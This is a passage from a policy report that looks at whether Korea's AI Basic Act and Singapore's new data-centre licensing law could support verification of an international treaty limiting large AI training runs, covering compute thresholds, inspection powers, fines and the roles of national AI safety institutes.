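Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with a total of at least 10^26 FLOP, a threshold the government set by presidential decree (the Enforcement Decree of January 2026). The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the minister. The minister decides the details of the measures and the submission. Developers must report even if no incident has occurred, whereas under the Japanese outline the government would hear from a company only after an incident or on request.

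Under the decree, a system that meets the computation threshold falls under the article only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and its risks could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists the same two conditions. A Korean developer that had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore argue that its system was not dangerous enough to count, whereas a chemical firm can tell whether it must declare by adding up its tonnes of chemicals. In a treaty, a risk condition like this would invite disputes over borderline cases.

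No Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP by the spring of 2026, according to Park. He cites Epoch AI, a research group, which estimates that two American models had passed it, Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 and GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26, though he calls such figures speculative. Developers have probably released other models above the threshold since. But passing it meets only the first of the three conditions, and Park names no system that the ministry has treated as meeting all of them. For now, any reports would come from foreign companies that presumably train their models outside Korea, where Korean officials could not visit the machines.

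The usefulness of Korea's 10^26 FLOP threshold depends on the treaty. About 12,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, running at full speed, would need 100 days to reach it. That is roughly the scale Baker and colleagues describe when they write of thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP, so any new run large enough for Article 32 would already be illegal. Their chip rules begin at 16 processors, which would need about 200 years to reach the Korean threshold.

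| | Article 32 and the decree | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting starts at | 10^26 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Other conditions | state-of-the-art technology and serious risk | none |
| Subject of the report | how the developer manages risks | the planned run, with code, data and estimated computation |
| Timing | after the developer has taken safety measures | before the run starts |
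| Hardware | not covered | separate register of chips |

The government could lower the 10^26 threshold to 10^24 without going back to the National Assembly, since the figure is in the decree and not in the Act. It could probably drop the two extra conditions in the same way. The critics, though, object to using computation at all. Park thinks the threshold needs rethinking because a model's abilities now also depend on how much computation it uses when it answers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, complains of "blunt regulatory triggers" in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025). The report's Korean edition counts compute thresholds among the rules that add paperwork without making companies more accountable. These are reasonable objections to computation as a measure of danger, but neither addresses a treaty's other reason for using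 it, which is that inspectors have some hope of checking it against chips and electricity bills.

The harder problem is who must report, because the Act's duties fall on "AI business operators" and it defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it. A company that trained a very large model and kept it for its own use would therefore seem to have no duty under Article 32. A data centre that rented out its processors would have none either, unless it also offered AI of its own. The ministry's guidelines support this reading, because they leave out businesses that only use AI internally. However, the definition of an operator includes government agencies and public institutions, which would help a treaty authority in a country where the state pays for some of the computing.

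### A representative in Korea

Many of the developers that Korea would want to question are foreign, and Article 36 is meant to give the ministry somebody in the country to deal with. A foreign AI business must appoint a domestic representative in writing and notify the ministry if it meets any one of four tests:

- total turnover of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year;
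- turnover from AI of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million users in Korea from October to December of the previous year;
- an earlier fine under the Act.

A developer whose chatbot averaged 1.5 million Korean users in the last three months of 2026 would thus need a representative in 2027, regardless of its revenue. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the representative submits the safety results that Article 32 requires, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is "high-impact", and supports the safety measures for high-impact systems. The Act uses that term for AI in sensitive uses such as energy supply, hiring and medical devices.

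The rule would help a treaty's national authority, which has to obtain figures by fixed dates and could do so more easily from a named person in Seoul than from a legal department in California. Failure to appoint a representative is also one of the few breaches for which the ministry can impose a fine without first issuing an order. But the tests measure sales and users, so a small foreign developer could rent a Korean data centre for a single training run, sell nothing in the country and stay below all four thresholds. A representative also might not know what was running on machines that the company rented from somebody else.

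### Entry on suspicion

Article 40 contains the powers that would matter most to an inspectorate. The minister can demand materials, send officials to investigate, and order a company to stop or correct a violation. Asia Economy, a Korean business newspaper, reported when the clause was new that officials could enter AI companies' offices and examine ledgers and documents. The ministry added the clause late, bringing it to the Assembly's bill subcommittee on 21 November 2024 and telling members it was for cases such as deepfake crimes. The full committee combined nineteen bills into one text five days later, so deputies had little time to consider other uses of the power of entry.

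According to Shin & Kim, the minister may investigate only after learning of an actual or suspected violation of the duties on transparency, safety or high-impact AI, or after receiving a report or complaint about one. The power therefore does not cover routine inspections. If a treaty organisation picked a Korean data centre at random and gave 48 hours' notice, Article 40 would not entitle the ministry to bring the organisation's inspectors into the site.

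A complaint is enough to trigger an investigation, which worried companies more than anything else in the clause. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, from April 2025, reported fears that a single complaint about an unlabelled image could bring investigators to a start-up and cripple it. The ministry replied that the decree might allow exceptions. In October 2025, the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and other large firms, asked for a clearer account of how the investigations would work.

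The ministry probably could not use the low trigger for a treaty. If a treaty organisation reported a gap in a Korean declaration, the ministry might treat the report as a complaint, but a complaint has to concern a breach of the Act, and leaving chips out of a treaty declaration would not be one. Korean courts have also stopped regulators from reading their statutes too broadly. In 2023 the Supreme Court cancelled a telecommunications regulator's sanctions against Facebook for rerouting its Korean traffic in a way that reduced service quality. The court found that this was not the kind of harm to users that the telecommunications law prohibited. A data-centre owner who challenged a treaty visit under Article 40 would have a good chance of winning.

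Article 40 goes furthest beyond Japan's plans in letting the minister order a company to stop or correct a violation. Japanese officials have confined their proposed orders to a service's safety measures, while the Korean minister can order an end to any violation of the Act's safety duties. This is still some way short of the power Scher and colleagues would require, which is to halt a training run, because a run that breaks a treaty limit may not breach any duty in the Act. However, Korea would be adding a ground for using an existing power rather than creating a new one.

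### The cost of refusing

Lawyers disagree about whether a company can be fined for refusing an inspection. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, lists both "refusing government inspections" and violating corrective orders as grounds for a fine. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, on a legal publisher's site, does not include refusal among the grounds under Article 43(1), which it gives as failure to give users the advance notice that the Act requires, failure of a foreign business to appoint a representative, and failure to comply with a corrective order issued for a violation of the Act.

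The narrower account is more likely to be right because it follows the paragraph that creates the fines. Cooley's phrase could easily be shorthand for the whole procedure, in which a company that resists receives an order and is fined for ignoring it. The Assembly amended the Act between the two summaries, but accounts of the amendment describe measures to promote the industry and mention no new penalty.

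On this reading, the Act lacks a clear way to make a company admit inspectors, which is the power a treaty would need most. The minister issues an order after finding a violation. A company that refuses entry may prevent the ministry from finding one, and it is doubtful whether the refusal is itself a violation that the minister can order the company to correct. General criminal law would presumably cover an owner who used force against officials, but it would be less help against one who refused entry without force.

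Late or missing reports go through the same sequence. If a developer does not send the ministry a report required under Article 32, the ministry can investigate this as a suspected violation and then order the developer to file. The developer faces a fine only if it ignores that order. A state that has to send its own declaration abroad by a fixed date cannot wait for all these steps, though they may be a sensible way to treat a company that has misunderstood a new law.

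The fine is at most 30 million won, or about $21,000. That is less than the price of one H100 processor, based on the roughly $500,000 that Scher and colleagues give for 16. The ¥100 million reported for the Japanese bill is about 30 times as much. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* calls the Act's enforcement moderate beside the EU's, which understates how weak it is. As in Japan, publicity and good relations with the government would probably matter more than the fine, but they would matter much less to a company that only rents machines in the country.

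### The grace period

The Ministry of Science and ICT has so far had little opportunity to show how it would use these powers. In April 2025 a member of the Assembly proposed delaying the Act's enforcement by three years, but her bill got too little support in committee. In July the ministry denied that it had decided on such a delay. It later promised at least a year without administrative fines at the start of enforcement, in a November 2025 press release titled *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*.

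By the time the Act took effect, the promised grace period had expanded to cover investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, and would last at least one year, according to Shin & Kim. Park reports that the ministry will still investigate cases that involve significant problems, such as loss of life or human rights abuses. An unreported training run that hurt nobody would not be such a case. The duties have applied since 22 January 2026, so a developer above the threshold is breaking the law if it files nothing, but the ministry has said that it will not normally pursue the breach before 22 January 2027 at the earliest.

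A treaty partner might accept a first year with most enforcement suspended, since states and firms also had much to learn under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is more troubling that the ministry suspended enforcement by announcement after the Assembly had declined to postpone the Act. If the ministry administered a treaty, other members would want some assurance that it could not do the same when an inspection was inconvenient.

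Changes to the Act since then have mostly been about promoting AI. The Assembly passed an amendment on 30 December 2025 that came into force in two parts, in January and on 21 July 2026. Shin & Kim explain that the second part needed new decree provisions, which the ministry published in draft in May. The draft adds jobseekers, farmers and others to the list of people whom the state considers disadvantaged in using AI, and sets up a procedure for giving AI products priority in public purchasing. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, also reports rules on investment funds for AI start-ups and on research institutes that universities and companies may set up with the minister's approval. None of these provisions changes the threshold, the power of entry or the fines.

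A more fundamental revision is under way. The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which the Act provides for, published an AI action plan with the ministry in February 2026. In one item, which Park translates, the council finds that the Act's regulatory provisions lack clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with other countries' rules. The council admits that it considered delaying the Act and chose to amend it afterwards as a second-best course. It told the ministry to prepare amendments on whom the Act protects, how duties are divided among developers, distributors and business users, how far a developer is responsible for later uses of its system, and the rules on transparency. The ministry formed a task force, though Park was unsure how much of this would reach the final bill.

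The council's list does not include investigation powers or penalties. Its separate instructions for the decree and guidelines include simpler record-keeping and reporting, whereas a treaty would require more of both. Korea could use the revision to add treaty provisions, but the present plan includes no steps towards them.

### The institute and its host

The Korean AI Safety Institute has a firmer legal footing than its Japanese counterpart because Article 12 of the Act is about it, though how firm is open to argument. The introduction to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, says the law "establishes" a safety research institute. The American government's International Trade Administration describes the Act more cautiously as providing legal grounds for one.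 The second description fits the history better, because the government had already created the institute by other means. It was a founding member of the international network in November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act.

This recognition would still have some value to a treaty partner, because a Korean government could not give AI safety to another body and neglect the institute without leaving an article of the Act unused. A Japanese cabinet, by comparison, could close J-AISI by rewriting a strategy. But being named in the Act does not guarantee the institute a budget, and it is not a separate agency. It belongs to and depends on the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory that mainly develops technology.

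The safety institute's best-documented work so far is drafting the guideline on Article 32 of the Act. The ministry assigned it this task in January 2025, when guidelines for the Act were divided among several technical bodies. The guideline, published on 22 January 2026 under the names of the ministry and ETRI, tells developers above the threshold how to meet their safety duties. Park finds that the ministry left this part of the Act largely as the Assembly had intended, but he calls the guideline's obligations broad and ambiguous and wants them refined.

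The arrangement already resembles a national authority with a technical arm, since the ministry holds the powers and experts outside it write the technical requirements. The next step would be for the institute's staff to read the reports that developers file and tell the ministry which ones look inconsistent or implausible. The people who wrote the guideline are the obvious candidates for this. As in Japan, checking declared training runs would be new work for the institute. ETRI's background in electronics and telecommunications may help, since monitoring the traffic between chips is closer to a telecommunications laboratory's usual work than to model testing, but the institute would have to recruit or borrow engineers with that background.

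The institute has no enforcement powers. Article 40 assigns investigations to the minister and the ministry's officials, and the ministry also imposes the fines. Two other articles could connect the institute with those powers. In the edition of the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Article 39 covers the delegation of authority and the entrustment of tasks to others, and Article 41 treats certain people as public officials when penalties apply. Korean statutes commonly use provisions like Article 41 to make outsiders who do official work liable to the same penalties as officials. If both articles cover the institute, the ministry might be able to have it check reports without a new law. But a court would probably want the law to state that the institute's staff may join inspection visits, because entry is a power over other people's property.

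### A regulator that promotes the industry

The ministry is well placed to be a national authority in one respect, because it has a history of regulating as well as promoting. Part of it comes from the former Ministry of Information and Communication, which supervised telephone companies and gradually extended its control to internet providers and digital platforms. The officials responsible for AI belong to that part of the ministry, not the part that runs science policy. Park criticises the choice of a single AI law for all industries as an attempt to gain authority over AI before other ministries did. But a treaty organisation might see some advantage in a ministry that wants the job and has long experience of supervising powerful companies.

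After industries complained that the Act would burden every business that used AI, the ministry narrowed it through its guidelines. Park gives the example of a company that buys a hiring system and uses it to judge applicants. Under the European rules, such a company has duties towards the applicants. The Korean guidelines treat it as a "user", whom the developer and the reseller have to protect, and give the applicants little protection. The ministry also noted that hardly any use of AI other than highly automated driving currently counts as high-impact. Whatever their merits, these decisions show how much a ministry can narrow a statute without amending it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but a court can depart from them only if someone sues.

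Promoting the AI industry is one of the ministry's main jobs. Article 1 of the Act includes national competitiveness among its aims. Judging by the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list, the Act's chapter on technology and industry now has 17 articles, while the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness has ten. The action plan's goal is to make Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI Policy Office, told reporters that the amended Act would strengthen the legal basis for fostering the industry, Digital Today reported. According to Park, officials have hinted that promotion was the Act's main purpose and that they included regulation to win over civic groups and progressive deputies.

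The conflict is clearest at data centres. A treaty authority would have to find them, register their chips and send inspectors to them. Article 25 of the Act provides for policies in support of AI data centres, so the ministry would be inspecting sites it had helped to build. It would already know where many of them were, which would help with the first task of drawing up a register. But an official who reported a violation at a subsidised centre would also be reporting a failure of the ministry's programme.

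Ministers direct the ministry, and a treaty would not require it to be independent of them. The Act's council also directs the ministry and has already instructed it to lighten the rules. Cooley describes the council as a control tower chaired by the president. Pressure from companies comes mostly from abroad. Park reports that the government weighed the views of American technology firms carefully, considering the alliance with the United States, trade disputes and access to American technology. If the United States belonged to the treaty, that pressure might ease, since the US government would have its own reasons to want Korean inspections to work. Otherwise, a Korean authority would be asking American companies for figures that their own government did not request.

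Korea could reduce the conflict without creating a new agency by putting treaty work in an office separate from the AI Policy Office, with its own budget and a duty to pass declarations on unchanged. This would protect individual findings from being quietly deleted, though the same minister would still be in charge of both offices. Giving treaty work to another ministry would provide a stronger separation, but it may be hard because ministries are already preparing competing AI bills, a problem noted in the action plan.

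### What an amendment would have to add

The Act already gives the ministry power to receive reports, enter premises and issue orders, so a treaty amendment could be fairly short. It would first need to create a duty to declare for anyone in Korea who owns or operates processors above the treaty's limit, or who carries out a training run above it, whether or not they provide AI to others. Lowering the Article 32 threshold by decree would bring in more models, but not hardware owners or developers who never release what they train. The Act's definition of AI technology already includes hardware, so the amendment would not introduce a subject new to the law. The drafters could leave the numbers to the decree, so that the government could update them when the treaty changes.

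Article 40 would also need to allow visits that an international agreement provides for, without requiring a suspicion or complaint. The text should name data centres as well as offices, because an inspector cannot establish from ledgers and documents how many chips are in a building. It should also let foreign inspectors and experts from the safety institute enter with the officials, and allow the minister to stop a training run that exceeds the treaty's limits. If the government wanted to keep the grace period for ordinary domestic cases, the amendment could state that the grace period does not apply to treaty duties.

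Article 43 would then also need to allow fines for refusing entry, missing the deadline for a declaration, and making a false declaration. The ceiling of 30 million won would have to rise a great deal. Almost any plausible fixed sum is small compared with the cost of a large training run, so a percentage of turnover or a daily penalty until the company admits inspectors would work better.

Confidential information needs its own provision. This would have to let the ministry give companies' declarations to the institute and the treaty organisation, and impose a duty of secrecy on everyone who handles them, with a penalty for breaking it. The amendment should also name the ministry, or whichever body the government prefers, as the national authority. Otherwise Korea would risk a dispute over which body responds to the treaty organisation, because the separate media and communications regulator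 claims that telecommunications law applies broadly to AI services too.

Passing all this would be harder than drafting it. The responsible committee in the Assembly also handles broadcasting, the subject of bitter party fights, and in 2024 eleven of its twenty members were former journalists while only three had worked in science or technology. Start-ups and large firms have already objected to visits based on suspicion, and they would object to visits without it too. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission would be likelier allies. They helped to defeat an earlier clause that would have made "allow first, regulate later" a principle of the Act, and the commission opposed postponing the Act's enforcement. But their concern has been the rights of people affected by AI, so a supporter of the treaty would have to persuade them that a register of chips is relevant to those rights.

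## Singapore: a foundation, a research institute and the statutory board behind both

Japan and Korea focus on the companies that offer AI. Singapore has no AI law, but it has begun to regulate data centres. On 7 October 2026 its Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which will require large data centres and cloud providers to hold a licence. Officials will be able to demand documents from licence holders and, with a magistrate's warrant, enter their premises even if they do not suspect a breach. The Bill leaves out AI developers and small sites, but it is a better starting point than the Japanese bill or the Korean Act for a treaty that relies on counting chips and inspecting data centres.

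The regulator under the new law is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board. Parliament sets up such boards by statute to do a particular public job under a minister. IMDA also backs the AI Verify Foundation and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which are easy to confuse with it and with each other. Of the three, only IMDA could plausibly be a national authority.

### Who does what

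| | AI Verify Foundation | Singapore AI Safety Institute | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA | a role given to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | statutory board under an act of 2016 |
| Work on AI | testing tools, accreditation of testers | research, tests with foreign institutes | policy, guidelines, international contacts |
| Direction | IMDA, as parent | IMDA leads, the centre does the technical work | the minister for digital development |
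| Power to compel companies | none | none | over data centres and cloud providers, once the new law takes effect |

Singapore designated an existing research centre as its AI Safety Institute rather than creating a separate organisation. According to the institute's *About Us*, IMDA is its "overall government agency". IMDA drafts policy and deals with foreign institutes and governments, while the centre leads the technical work. As in Korea, this arrangement resembles a national authority with a technical arm.

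IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre with a grant of S$50 million (about US$39 million). The grant began in October 2022, a year before any country had announced an AI safety institute. It pays for research on all kinds of "trust technologies", including ways for companies to share data, so it is a poor measure of how much Singapore spends on AI safety. The centre aims to train 100 researchers in digital trust, which is a target for the country's workforce and not a count of the institute's staff.

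### A test that the company runs on itself

The Foundation's best-known product is AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit. IMDA developed it with private companies so that organisations could use standardised tests to check their AI systems against ethical principles. *AI Watch*, a guide to AI rules from the law firm White & Case, notes that IMDA has matched the framework to the American government's AI risk framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company can therefore reuse much of its work on one of these for the others.

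The company decides which system to test, prepares the data and runs the tests. It has no duty to send anything to the state. The Foundation invites users to fill in a form about their experience, which covers the system they tested, how long the testing took, what difficulties they met and what they learned, but not the test scores.

This is useful to a bank that wants to know whether its loan software treats applicants fairly, but it is not verification, because the party making the claim chooses the system, runs the test and decides who sees the result. A company could test an early version, fix nothing and not disclose the results. The framework also doesn't examine training runs, which a treaty verifier would need to check. If a developer trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and built a customer-service assistant on it, the assistant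 might do very well on every test in the toolkit, but the results would show nothing about the training run.

The Foundation has since brought in outside testers. Its Global AI Assurance Sandbox pairs companies with specialist testing firms and has tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors since February 2025, according to *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026). IMDA used lessons from the pilot to write a "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models. Outside testing removes the most obvious weakness of self-testing, but the companies in the sandbox volunteered, and a company with something to hide would presumably not join.

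### Could accredited testers check declarations?

On 18 May 2026 Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the Foundation will run. Businesses find it hard to identify capable testers because nobody has clearly defined what a qualified tester is, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026). In July the Foundation was refining the programme's scope with industry and taking expressions of interest. It still expected to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026, so no firm had been accredited yet.

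The AI Verify Foundation's accreditation programme is for companies that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service. A company that sells only a testing product does not qualify. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors will check the applicant's testing methods against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit. They will also look at the applicant's track record, finances, capacity to do the work and commitment to doing business in Singapore, and at whether it really offers what it advertises. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

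The programme as designed would not supply the right experts to check treaty declarations, although a government short of engineers might want to hire such firms because they could add capacity quickly and spare Singapore from keeping a large permanent staff for a few dozen sites. The programme's testers examine how an application behaves, whereas a declaration concerns chips, electricity and training logs. They test within a scope agreed in advance and do not cover later changes, and the Foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. These limits are sensible for a commercial service, but a developer that wanted to conceal a training run could keep it out of the agreed scope.

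The Foundation offers to introduce accredited firms to potential customers, so a tester's income will come from the companies it tests. This is a further difficulty, because companies might avoid hiring a tester known for finding undeclared computing.

The new infrastructure law contains a better model, under which IMDA may order a licensee to undergo an audit by an auditor IMDA has approved or appointed. If the state chose the auditor, set the questions and received the findings, the auditor's status as a private company would matter much less. Singapore could create a similar category of auditors for a treaty, with its own entry test in data-centre engineering and a ban on auditing their own clients. IMDA would still have to decide what the findings meant and whether to act on them. The accreditation programme might then be little more than a helpful list of firms with good general standing.

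### The companies inside the Foundation

The Foundation's members include many of the companies it would have to check under a treaty. The AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* quotes Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Adobe and Bitdeer AI, which rents out computing for AI. Several other members sell AI testing or assurance and might apply to the Foundation for accreditation.

This membership is an advantage for writing tests, because companies know where their systems fail and are more likely to use a tool they helped design. The consultancy BGA, another member, values the Foundation as a chance for companies "to shape the way AI technologies, testing, and regulation are co-developed". Such influence is normal in a standards body, but it would be alarming in an inspectorate.

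IMDA's ownership limits the companies' influence because IMDA can overrule the Foundation, but it would not make the Foundation appear impartial. Other treaty members would have to believe that Alibaba Cloud's declaration was scrutinized as closely as one from a company outside the Foundation, and Alibaba Cloud's rivals would have to trust the Foundation with their secrets. Singapore can avoid these problems by giving the Foundation no role in individual cases.

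### Testing one model in several countries

The institute has more experience than the Foundation of work that resembles a treaty's, because it tests AI together with other governments. With members of the international network of institutes it tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, in several languages. The testers used Moonshot, an open-source evaluation tool from Singapore. The institute has also worked with single partners, including three of the other four countries that concern us here:

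- with Japan, on translating local safety benchmarks into other languages;
- with Canada, on whether a language model that grades answers does so consistently across languages;
- with Korea, on whether AI agents leak data while doing routine tasks.

The exercise with Canada deals with a problem that any treaty with shared tests would face. Evaluators often use one language model, the "judge", to grade the answers of another, because people cannot read thousands of answers quickly. If the judge is stricter in English than in Malay, Singapore and Canada could test the same model and report different levels of safety even if it behaved the same in both languages. Translation can cause a similar error by making a dangerous request vaguer, since a refusal rate measured with the vaguer version is not comparable with one measured with the original.

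Before two countries can compare results, they have to agree on the translations, the judge and the agent's setup, as well as the model. Institutes that have already debated these choices would be better placed to write a treaty's testing rules. They would also know which differences between two reports need investigating and which come from the testing method.

The exercises are less relevant to inspections, because the institutes cooperate and none of them is checking a claim that another government or a company has reason to falsify. A treaty that limited training would also need two teams to reach the same figure for the computation used when given the same logs and power records. The institutes' published topics do not include such a test. It would be a natural next exercise for the network, and Singapore would be a good place to hold it because it has many data centres.

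### What the new law can compel

No Singapore law requires an AI developer to report a training run. White & Case found no law that regulates AI directly and no designated AI regulator. Older statutes cover certain uses. For example, a company must register a medical device that contains AI, but that duty does not cover a general model. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026), Teo told Parliament in March 2026 that the government would progressively strengthen safeguards for high-risk systems such as frontier models. She did not commit the government to a statute.

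The rules for infrastructure are much stricter. REACH's *Cybersecurity (Amendment) Bill 2023* (2023), a consultation draft on the government's feedback portal, proposed extending the existing Cybersecurity Act to providers of major digital infrastructure, and Parliament adopted the amendments in 2024. Most major data centres will have to report incidents much as operators of critical systems already do. But the amendments concern cyberattacks, and officials would not learn from a report of a break-in what the machines were computing.

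The Digital Infrastructure Act covers more, creating two licences that IMDA will issue. The resilience licence is for data centres that serve outside customers and have a "critical IT load" of at least 10 megawatts (MW), and for cloud providers that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. The energy licence is for data centres of 3 MW or more. Singapore has about 70 data centres, about two-thirds of which meet the thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. An authority could visit them all within a year.

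A site's critical IT load is the maximum power it is designed to supply to computing and network equipment. An operator can find this figure in its plans, which leaves less room for dispute than Korea's threshold. If an operator in Singapore or abroad claims to be too small to need a licence, IMDA can demand information to check the claim.

The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), as the government introduced it in September, sets out the detailed powers. An IMDA officer may demand any document reasonably needed to check whether a licensee is complying with the law, its licence or a code of practice. The licensee cannot refuse on the grounds that a customer contract has a confidentiality clause. This matters for data centres because their operators have usually promised customers secrecy.

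Officers may enter a licensee's premises with the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant. The magistrate must be satisfied that entry is necessary for a listed purpose, such as checking compliance or checking whether information given to IMDA is correct. Suspicion is not required, though a magistrate might still ask why a visit was needed. Once inside, officers may examine and photograph equipment, take measurements, copy records, operate the electronic equipment and question anyone they find there. These powers are closer to routine inspection than those in the Korean Act or the Japanese outline.

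The penalties for refusal are also heavier. A person who obstructs an officer or knowingly gives false information can go to prison for up to 12 months, be fined up to S$10,000, or both. Managers who knew of a company's offence and did nothing can also be liable. For most breaches of the licensing rules, IMDA can impose a penalty of up to S$1 million (about US$780,000) or 10 per cent of the licensee's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. Korea's maximum is a small fraction of that. IMDA can also suspend or revoke a licence, which threatens a data centre's whole business.

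### What the law would miss

These powers serve security, continuity of service and energy efficiency, but a treaty would need them to enforce limits on training. A foreign developer could install 5,000 of its own processors in a 12 MW data centre in Singapore and start a training run. IMDA licenses the data centre's operator, who may know how much power the machines draw but not what they compute. IMDA cannot send the developer a routine demand for documents, because the developer holds no licence. Officers could question the developer's engineers if they met them in the building, but only for purposes listed in the law, which do not include enforcing a limit on training.

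IMDA might try to close this gap through licence conditions. It can attach any conditions it chooses to a resilience licence and can change them later, after giving the licensee at least 28 days to comment. IMDA could probably defend a condition requiring a yearly list of processors on security or resilience grounds. A condition requiring the operator to report its customers' training runs would be much harder to connect with keeping services running, and a licensee could challenge it.

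Size is a bigger problem under a strict treaty. A server with eight H100 processors draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so a data centre just under 3 MW could run about 2,400 of them. At full speed they would perform 10^24 operations in about five days. A developer could exceed the training limit of Scher and colleagues in a building that needs no licence. Their chip register, which starts at 16 processors, would also include many sites that IMDA has never had to regulate. The far higher threshold of Baker and colleagues would fit the Singapore law much better.

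The minister can change the thresholds for the resilience licence by order, and Parliament can revoke the order. But a service counts as major only if its failure would disrupt many businesses, so she could not use an order to cover a small cluster that serves only its operator. The act itself sets the 3 MW figure for the energy licence, and only Parliament can lower it.

Some large sites also fall outside the rules. According to a footnote in *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a statement by the digital ministry (MDDI), data centres that a company uses solely for its own purposes do not need a resilience licence. A developer that trained models in its own building would therefore need only the energy licence. Government data centres on government premises and university data centres that exist to support research are exempt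 from the energy licence. The exempt universities include Nanyang, which hosts the AI Safety Institute. If a treaty covered university computing, the institute's staff would have to recuse themselves from their own university's declaration.

IMDA also cannot stop a training run as such, because its directions must concern a licensee's duties under the act. The minister's emergency powers, which carry prison terms of up to ten years for disobedience, apply only to serious threats arising from a danger to a major infrastructure service. Suspending a data centre's licence would end a forbidden run but also cut off every other customer in the building.

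The law is not yet in force. The newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in September that the government expected it to take effect in early 2027, after which existing operators will have six months to apply for a licence. The technical requirements will follow from 2027. IMDA will therefore spend the coming year on its first licences, and nobody can yet judge how willing it is to enter a building when the owner objects.

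### A regulator that awards the capacity it inspects

IMDA's statute gives it a firmer legal basis than J-AISI or the Korean institute. It can also collect regular licence fees, so its inspections need not depend on a supplementary budget. But it is not independent of the government. The minister approves its regulations, can exempt any company from the act, and has the final say on appeals against its decisions. A treaty would not forbid any of this, but the power to exempt should not extend to treaty duties, or the minister alone could remove a site from inspection.

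IMDA's promotional mission is harder to work around. The agency describes its job as building a vibrant digital economy. According to MDDI's *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), when IMDA assesses a data centre's application for an energy licence, it may consider how important the applicant's business is to Singapore's economy. The government also rations new capacity because land and power are scarce. In August 2026 it awarded 200 MW to four operators, and companies that promise economic benefits in return for capacity will have those promises written into their licences. An official who reported one of these operators to a treaty organisation would be exposing a company that Singapore had picked for its value to the country.

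Scarcity might also make IMDA tougher, since an operator that loses its place in Singapore cannot easily get another, and other companies are waiting for the capacity. Pressure to be lenient is likely to come from competition abroad. During the debate on the bill, members of Parliament asked whether the new requirements could push investment towards regional rivals. They could ask the same about treaty inspections unless those rivals had also joined the treaty.

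### Dividing the seven duties

IMDA would do most of the work. It would identify those who must declare, starting from its list of licensed sites, demand their declarations and punish refusal. It would also be the treaty organisation's point of contact, since it already represents Singapore in dealings with foreign AI institutes. It would need an enabling law that imposed duties on chip owners and developers, licensed or not, and made a treaty inspection sufficient grounds for a warrant. A magistrate would have to be available at short notice, because 48 hours leaves little time for a hearing.

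The institute would check the declarations and advise on site. IMDA could probably appoint its researchers as officers under the present law, which provides for people who perform duties for IMDA without being ordinary employees. The secrecy rules already cover anyone who assists IMDA, and breaking them can lead to prison. Singapore has therefore solved much of the problem of giving experts access to confidential material, while Japan and Korea have not yet settled it. The institute would still have to recruit data-centre engineers.

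Foreign inspectors would still need a right to enter with the officers. The secrecy rules would also need a small extension. The Parliament of Singapore's bill allows IMDA to disclose confidential information under an agreement with a foreign country if that country promises to keep it secret and disclosure is unlikely to harm the public interest. A treaty organisation is not a country, so the enabling law would have to add such organisations and waive the public-interest condition where a declaration was due.

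The Foundation would take no part in individual cases. The infrastructure act lets IMDA delegate its powers only to individual officers, and expressly bars delegation to certain companies connected with IMDA. The Foundation could maintain open-source testing tools and train private auditors, as long as IMDA chose the auditors and received their reports.

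## Canada: an office inside a ministry, with no AI act

Canada has less law to build on than Japan, Korea or Singapore. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) is an office inside the federal industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). The institute has no statute of its own, and no Canadian law requires developers to report training runs. The government proposed a general AI act in 2022, with a commissioner to help enforce it, but the bill died in January 2025 and ministers have not reintroduced it. In 2026, after a mass shooting, ministers asked OpenAI for safety information that they had no power to demand. OpenAI's response gives some idea of how well voluntary treaty declarations would work in Canada.

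### Fifty million dollars for three organisations

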